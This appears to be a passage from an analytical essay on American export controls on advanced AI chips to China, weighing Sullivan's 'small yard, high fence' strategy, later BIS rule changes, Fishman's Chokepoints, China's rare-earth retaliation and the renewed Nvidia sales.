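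It is hard to use the chokepoint both to set conditions on sales and to deny them, because conditions influence only a buyer who expects to keep buying. Once BIS had adopted a presumption of denial for the best chips, it had little left to withhold from China, and Chinese developers had good reason to switch to chips that came with no American conditions. Suleyman's proposal therefore looks more promising for almost any other country than for China. Nvidia's hold on the market was also weaker at the time. Fishman's book puts its share at 70 percent, well below the threshold he later set for a chokepoint.

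### How small the yard was

After Sullivan left office, an interviewer asked him how seeking the largest possible lead was consistent with a "small yard". In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he replied that the yard covered only "exquisite high-end technologies" with national security uses, and that China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and electronics. The aim of the largest possible lead referred to computing power for AI. He said the administration was convinced even before the release of ChatGPT that AI would "transform basically everything", so limiting China to chips one generation old was not enough.

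This reconciles the two phrases only if the size of the yard means the number of products in it, rather than the range of activities that the controls affect. The report that SCSP released at its September 2022 summit compares general-purpose technologies to electricity, which changed industries far beyond the one where it began. If AI will transform basically everything, a limit on the chips that train it affects hospitals, banks and car factories as well as weapons laboratories. Sacks had seen this difficulty in 2019, when she noted that the same facial recognition software could help target a drone strike or identify a customer in a shop. AI chips easily pass her third test, because the United States was far ahead, but they fit the first less well, because civilians use them as well as armed forces.

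A fixed limit also covers more ordinary products over time, since a chip that only data centres can afford in one year may be in home computers a few years later. Triolo objects that the factory limit of 16/14 nanometres was out of date from the start, because leading chipmakers were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres. He treats this as a failure to keep up with the industry, but a limit that fell further behind every year suited officials who wanted the largest possible lead.

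BIS then extended the rules three times. In October 2023 it removed the link-speed threshold, which had let Nvidia sell the A800. That change also brought the GeForce RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for gamers, under the rules. BIS also restricted chips with processing scores as low as 1,600 if they had enough performance for their area, and it applied the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop chips from reaching China through them. Time magazine's *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023) called the changes both an attempt to close loopholes and "a sharp escalation". According to CSIS, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to fit just under a new limit, she would control it "the very next day".

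In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, memory chips stacked in layers close to the processor, to the controls. It can supply data more than 130 times as fast as ordinary memory, according to CSIS, and AI chips sit idle if data arrives too slowly. BIS also put 140 more companies on the Entity List and extended its control over chipmaking tools produced abroad. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it published the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, exempted eighteen close allies and capped the computing power most other countries could import. Companies could get more chips by meeting American security requirements, the closest BIS came to Suleyman's idea. The second Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect.

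Most of these changes responded to a real evasion or gap, and the main target was still computing power for AI. Sullivan can fairly say that the controls covered few kinds of goods, but by January 2025 they applied to most of the world. Geoffrey Gertz, in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), argues that the strategy combined two goals "inherently in conflict": to transform the competition over technology and to leave the global economic order undisturbed.

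### Containment and the "fool's errand"

Chinese leaders did not accept that the controls were narrow. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Keith Lamb (2022), a columnist for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, had already attributed a "Cold War mentality" to the administration's strategy in a response to Sullivan's September speech. Some Western analysts also used the word "containment". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the controls as "a form of economic containment", and *Fenced In* (Picarsic and de la Bruyère 2024) called the small yard a "re-branded version" of containment.

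At Brookings, Sullivan rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade" and pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before. Fortune (2023) reports that Raimondo said in China in August 2023 that "we do not seek to decouple or to hold China's economy back". Sullivan later told The Wire China that American policy was nothing like that of the Cold War, when the United States sold its rival none of its technology. That overstates the contrast, since *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of both periods, describes the West's Cold War export controls as an effort to deny the Soviet bloc cutting-edge military technology. Sullivan also said that the small yard was partly a signal to Beijing that Washington could do more and was choosing not to, which he gave as a reason China's early retaliation was mild.

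The trade figures are good evidence against the charge of decoupling but weak evidence against the charge of containment in AI, because China could buy record amounts of American soybeans and aircraft without gaining any more access to the best chips.

Raimondo's own remarks show the same tension. In December 2023 she said of the most advanced chips, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023). Three months later she promised to "do whatever it takes" (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024, three weeks after BIS had extended the rules again, she told The Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024).

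This was less of a reversal than it sounds. Ward and Fitch report that she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing, but regarded export controls as little more than "speed bumps" and believed the United States had to "run faster". She also had reason to defend the CHIPS Act, which she had lobbied Congress to pass and which Donald Trump, who was about to take office, had called a bad deal. Her view is close to the old sliding scale, in which a country stays ahead mainly through its own progress. Sullivan had also put investment first in September 2022, so they differed mostly over how much denying China technology could add.

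Other Biden officials told the Journal that Chinese chips performed worse than American designs, which gave American companies and the US military an edge. Sullivan has argued that Beijing wants the restrictions lifted "because they are effective", and he accuses the Chinese government of spreading the idea that resistance is futile (The Wire China printed both remarks). Beijing's objections show that the controls hurt, but it would object to any measure that raised its costs, even one that failed to slow it down. The defenders have a better argument. With the limit frozen and the best chips improving quickly, a delay of even a year or two leaves China much further behind, so the controls can be worthwhile without stopping it. Whether Raimondo's objection holds then depends on how much time China lost and what the United States gave up to cause the delay.

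## What the controls achieved and what they cost

Fishman gives his own assessment of the controls in the last three chapters and conclusion of *Chokepoints*. He finished the book before the second Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China far better chips and before China's restrictions on rare earths closed an American car factory, so his account needs to be supplemented with later evidence.

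### Fishman's verdict

At the end of August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. Fishman tells the story in chapter 67, "Breaking the Chokepoints", and compares the phone with the latest iPhone. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had used technology from two American toolmakers. The October 2022 controls could block new machine sales and keep American engineers away, but SMIC still had the machines it had acquired earlier.

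Fishman puts Chinese chipmaking about five years behind the leaders, citing articles from 2023, and does not treat the Mate 60 Pro as proof that the controls failed. His estimate fits the dates, since TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres, the class of the phone's processor, in 2018. He also describes a booming underground market in Nvidia chips and a new state fund of about $40 billion for China's chip industry, with Huawei leading the effort. He adds in a note that fraud had tainted earlier Chinese investments in chips and that much of the money had been wasted. By his account, the controls delayed China and cost it money, but also gave it a strong reason to stop depending on American technology.

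Max Harris complained in the Financial Times that Fishman too rarely gives his own opinion of the policies he describes. Fishman is more direct in his 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which divides economic weapons into those meant to stigmatise a country, to weaken it or to coerce it. He calls the chip controls "a strategy of attrition", so the test is how much capability China has lost, not whether Beijing has changed its behaviour. He also thinks it is rarely wise to tighten restrictions step by step, because the target begins adapting at once. He does not apply this criticism to the October 2022 controls, but it fits them. Nvidia sold the A800 in China for a year, and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines while Washington was still negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese.

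### Advanced chips

Early press coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes reports that Biden's restrictions had "hobbled" China's chip industry and that Trump's sanctions had left Huawei "decimated". Few analysts would make those claims now. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count several hundred deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in China, which use the older method of printing chips. They expect these machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, in 2026. To get fine patterns from DUV machines, a factory prints one layer in several passes, which takes longer than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and spoils more chips.

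Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* argues against the controls, pointing out that SMIC has repeatedly pushed foreign machines beyond their rated limits and that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen that could make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale as early as 2026. Estevez considers the controls a success. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), he puts the Chinese "a couple of generations behind" and says the controls on tools have impaired their ability to increase production.

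Both can be right. China makes chips that BIS tried to stop it from producing, but a factory that starts making 7-nanometre chips in 2026 is eight years behind TSMC. The forecast of millions of dies is also an estimate of what the machines could print, not of how many processors Huawei will sell. One AI processor may contain several dies, some dies will not work, and each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has restricted since December 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter controls on DUV machines and their servicing, so they have no reason to play down the threat.

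It is harder to say which control caused the lag. The Dutch had withheld SMIC's EUV machine years before October 2022, and that decision probably explains most of the gap between SMIC's most advanced chips and TSMC's. The October 2022 controls should matter more for how many advanced chips SMIC can make and what share of them work, but SMIC does not publish those figures.

### Computing power

Sullivan said the aim of the largest possible lead referred to computing power for AI. China can get that power from AI chips that Huawei designs, Nvidia chips bought legally or smuggled in, and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Counting only Huawei's chips would therefore miss some of the computing power Chinese developers can use.

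The controls have probably reduced the total computing power available to Chinese companies, which could otherwise have filled their data centres with Nvidia's best chips. The size of the reduction depends partly on how many chips those companies smuggled or rented instead.

Nobody knows how large the smuggled share is. Fishman's evidence for the underground market includes a Reuters report from June 2023. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described smuggling as "reportedly widespread" and Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. At present, a seller may know only where the first buyer said the chips were going. According to Chatham House, the Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in spring 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

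Huawei's own chips could add substantially to the total. Fedasiuk and Torres expect the company to package dies made on China's DUV machines into high-end AI processors. They think it could produce enough of these to challenge American leadership in AI unless Washington and its allies tighten the controls. Weaker chips can answer users more easily than they can train large models, so Huawei could replace some of the Nvidia chips used to answer users well before it replaces those used for training.

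### AI models

Some observers think China's models are much closer in quality to American ones. In his 2026 essay, Fishman quotes Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who wrote after recent trips to China that the country was "at parity or pulling ahead" in several technologies, notably AI. The quotation includes no test results, and elsewhere in the essay Fishman assumes the United States is still ahead.

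A country with less computing power can stay close in AI for several reasons. A lab needs enough chips to train one good model, whereas a national industry also needs chips to run models for hundreds of millions of users. Chinese researchers can read published methods and train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. They could also rent American chips in foreign data centres.

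Neither a strong Chinese model nor an American lead proves whether the controls worked, because China may have trained the model on American chips and American labs might have led without the controls. Chatham House argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That may well be true, but the controls could still have slowed China down, which was their purpose.

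### Rare earths and the return of Nvidia

China's early retaliation was limited. In July 2023, nine months after the October controls, Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. China controls nearly all the world's gallium, but the restrictions did not force Washington to change its policy.

Ratner and Danby (2026) recount in *The Fault Lines in China's Power* that President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, and that average American levies on Chinese goods rose to nearly 75 percent. Two days after the announcement, Beijing announced comparable duties and put export controls on seven rare earths. Within weeks, Fishman writes, Ford had temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon was searching for other suppliers of a mineral it needed for Tomahawk cruise missiles. The administration agreed to reduce the tariffs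 if China suspended the restrictions.

That summer the administration also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which officials had halted in the spring. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to comply with the October 2023 limits. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says the decision to resume sales angered Washington's national security experts.

An American export control set off the next clash. Camba (2026) reports in *The Burn and the Choke* that the administration extended its restrictions on 29 September to the foreign affiliates of companies it had already targeted, and that Beijing announced new licensing rules for rare earths ten days later. Fishman describes a Chinese plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths. The plan closely resembled the foreign direct product rule, with Chinese minerals in place of American tools. Washington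 withdrew its new measure and began to loosen the limits on Nvidia.

In December 2025 the administration dropped the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case under strict conditions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Under BIS's formula, its processing score is roughly 15,800, more than three times the October 2022 threshold. Nvidia was already selling a newer generation, so for approved buyers Washington had returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

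Officials defended the sales by arguing that they would make China dependent on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted China "addicted" to them, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others wanted tighter limits. Fishman thinks either policy could make sense, depending on whether Washington wants to deter an attack on Taiwan or weaken China's forces before a war. Deterrence would mean letting China become dependent and threatening to cut off its supply, while weakening its forces would mean cutting off the supply now. Estevez doubts that the dependence would last. He says selling American technology to China "just puts a foundation for the Chinese stack", meaning that Chinese companies would build on it until they could supply their own.

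The October 2022 controls did not cause all of the damage from China's rare-earth restrictions. Trump's tariffs provoked the April restrictions, and China had blocked rare-earth exports to Japan as early as 2010. But the autumn clash followed directly from an American export control, and China had spent the intervening years building a legal system for sanctions and export controls like the American one. China may have shown restraint early on simply because it was not ready to retaliate, though Pottinger and Sullivan had both seen that restraint as encouraging.

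The economist Adam Posen argued in Foreign Affairs in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one. Fishman replies that advanced chip technology, jet engines and the dollar are much harder to replace than rare earths, which other countries have the technical ability to process, although doing so is expensive and dirty. Camba likewise expects the chip controls to outlast China's rare-earth weapon. Fishman and Camba are probably right about the long run. In 2025, however, American factories ran short of rare earths within weeks, and even Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's optimistic forecast was that breaking China's hold would take two years. Fishman himself says that Washington's main weakness is its low tolerance for pain, which concedes much of Posen's point for the next few years.

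In January 2026 Estevez expected no major changes to the controls that year because of Trump's deal with Xi. The administration nonetheless extended them from hardware to AI systems in 2026 by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Export controls now also cover remote cloud services, through which foreign companies can use advanced chips without importing them.

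Congress may go further. The MATCH Act, which was advancing in October, is meant to stop ASML from selling its DUV machines to China. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills, according to Chatham House.

### The critics and the impossible trinity

Several reviewers doubt that economic weapons achieve much beyond damage. Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist at Dartmouth, praised *Chokepoints* in the journal Business Economics but found that the pressure it describes had a disappointing record of producing influence. Chris Clague made a similar argument in "Sanctions: Failure by Other Means", published in Survival. This is a serious objection to the sanctions on Iran and Russia, which were supposed to change those governments' behaviour. It applies less to the October 2022 controls, because officials wanted to deny China computing power whatever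 Beijing decided to do. But Washington later used chip controls to bargain, when it began easing them during a dispute over rare earths, and controls that officials trade away no longer weaken China.

Charles Wessner of CSIS objects that delaying a rival is not the same as leading. Sullivan and Raimondo would agree, since both put investment at home first. But the controls that delay China may also make it harder for the United States to lead. Triolo, in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, says the controls did "major collateral damage" to American makers of chipmaking tools, one of the few parts of the industry in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing. Sales to China helped pay for these companies' research, and Chinese toolmakers have gained the customers they lost. Foreign Policy in Focus cites a February 2026 analysis in American Affairs that found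 China's toolmakers had reached a maturity that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier.

Estevez answers such complaints by saying "It's a big world out there" and that companies can find other customers. That is a good answer for Nvidia, whose chips are in demand almost everywhere, but a weaker one for the toolmakers, because China was their largest market and only a few companies build advanced chip factories.

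Quinn Slobodian gives the harshest judgement in *Damming the Big Ocean*, a June 2026 review in The New York Review of Books. He calls the whole American project of economic warfare "a failure" that has left the United States arguably more isolated and vulnerable than ever, and doubts that Fishman recognises the failure he is describing. This verdict is too broad for the chip controls, because Chinese chipmakers are still years behind and the controls on tools have probably limited how many advanced chips they can make. The claim that the United States is more vulnerable is harder to rebut after 2025. Fishman accepts part of it in his 2026 essay, where he blames the erosion of American advantages partly on Washington's careless use of them.

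He had also explained in the book why such vulnerability was likely. The impossible trinity holds that a country can have any two of economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition, but not all three for long. In the 1990s the United States could depend on foreign suppliers and feel secure because it did not expect serious competition. Lynch's *China, Iran weaponized the global economy to beat the U.S. at its own game* quotes Fishman as saying that the global economy was "designed for the benign environment of the 1990s". During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union competed but felt economically secure because they hardly traded. Today the United States and China compete while depending on each other, so neither feels secure because the other can hurt it.

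The trinity explains the direction of events better than it predicts how far they will go. A country can become reasonably secure without giving up all trade with a rival. On rare earths, Fishman recommends developing just enough production elsewhere to break China's monopoly, not replacing every Chinese supplier. That would leave considerable interdependence, which suggests that the trade-off among the three conditions is a matter of degree.

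Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, asks what happens when every power follows this kind of advice. He summarises an article he wrote with Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan, which argues that governments focus on their own leverage and forget how others will react. When one country strengthens its hold on a chokepoint, others feel threatened and do the same, which leaves them all less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Fishman knows the problem well. He uses the same term in chapter 66 and cites John Herz, who introduced it in 1950. Farrell's argument applies more strongly to the 2026 essay, in which Fishman tells Washington to prepare credible ways to escalate so that Beijing will back down. China could read those preparations as a reason to tighten its own grip on rare earths.

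Fishman proposes that the United States and its allies reduce their dependence together, in a bloc large enough to keep most of the benefits of trade. He cites research by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared market makes it less valuable to the rest and so encourages them to leave too. Coordination could prevent that among allies, but it would not remove the rivalry with China, and the allies have their own doubts. If ASML stops selling DUV machines to China, Beijing may withhold rare earths in return. An ASML vice-president recalled reacting to the word "chokepoint" with "I don't want to be choked", in a New Yorker article that Farrell quotes.
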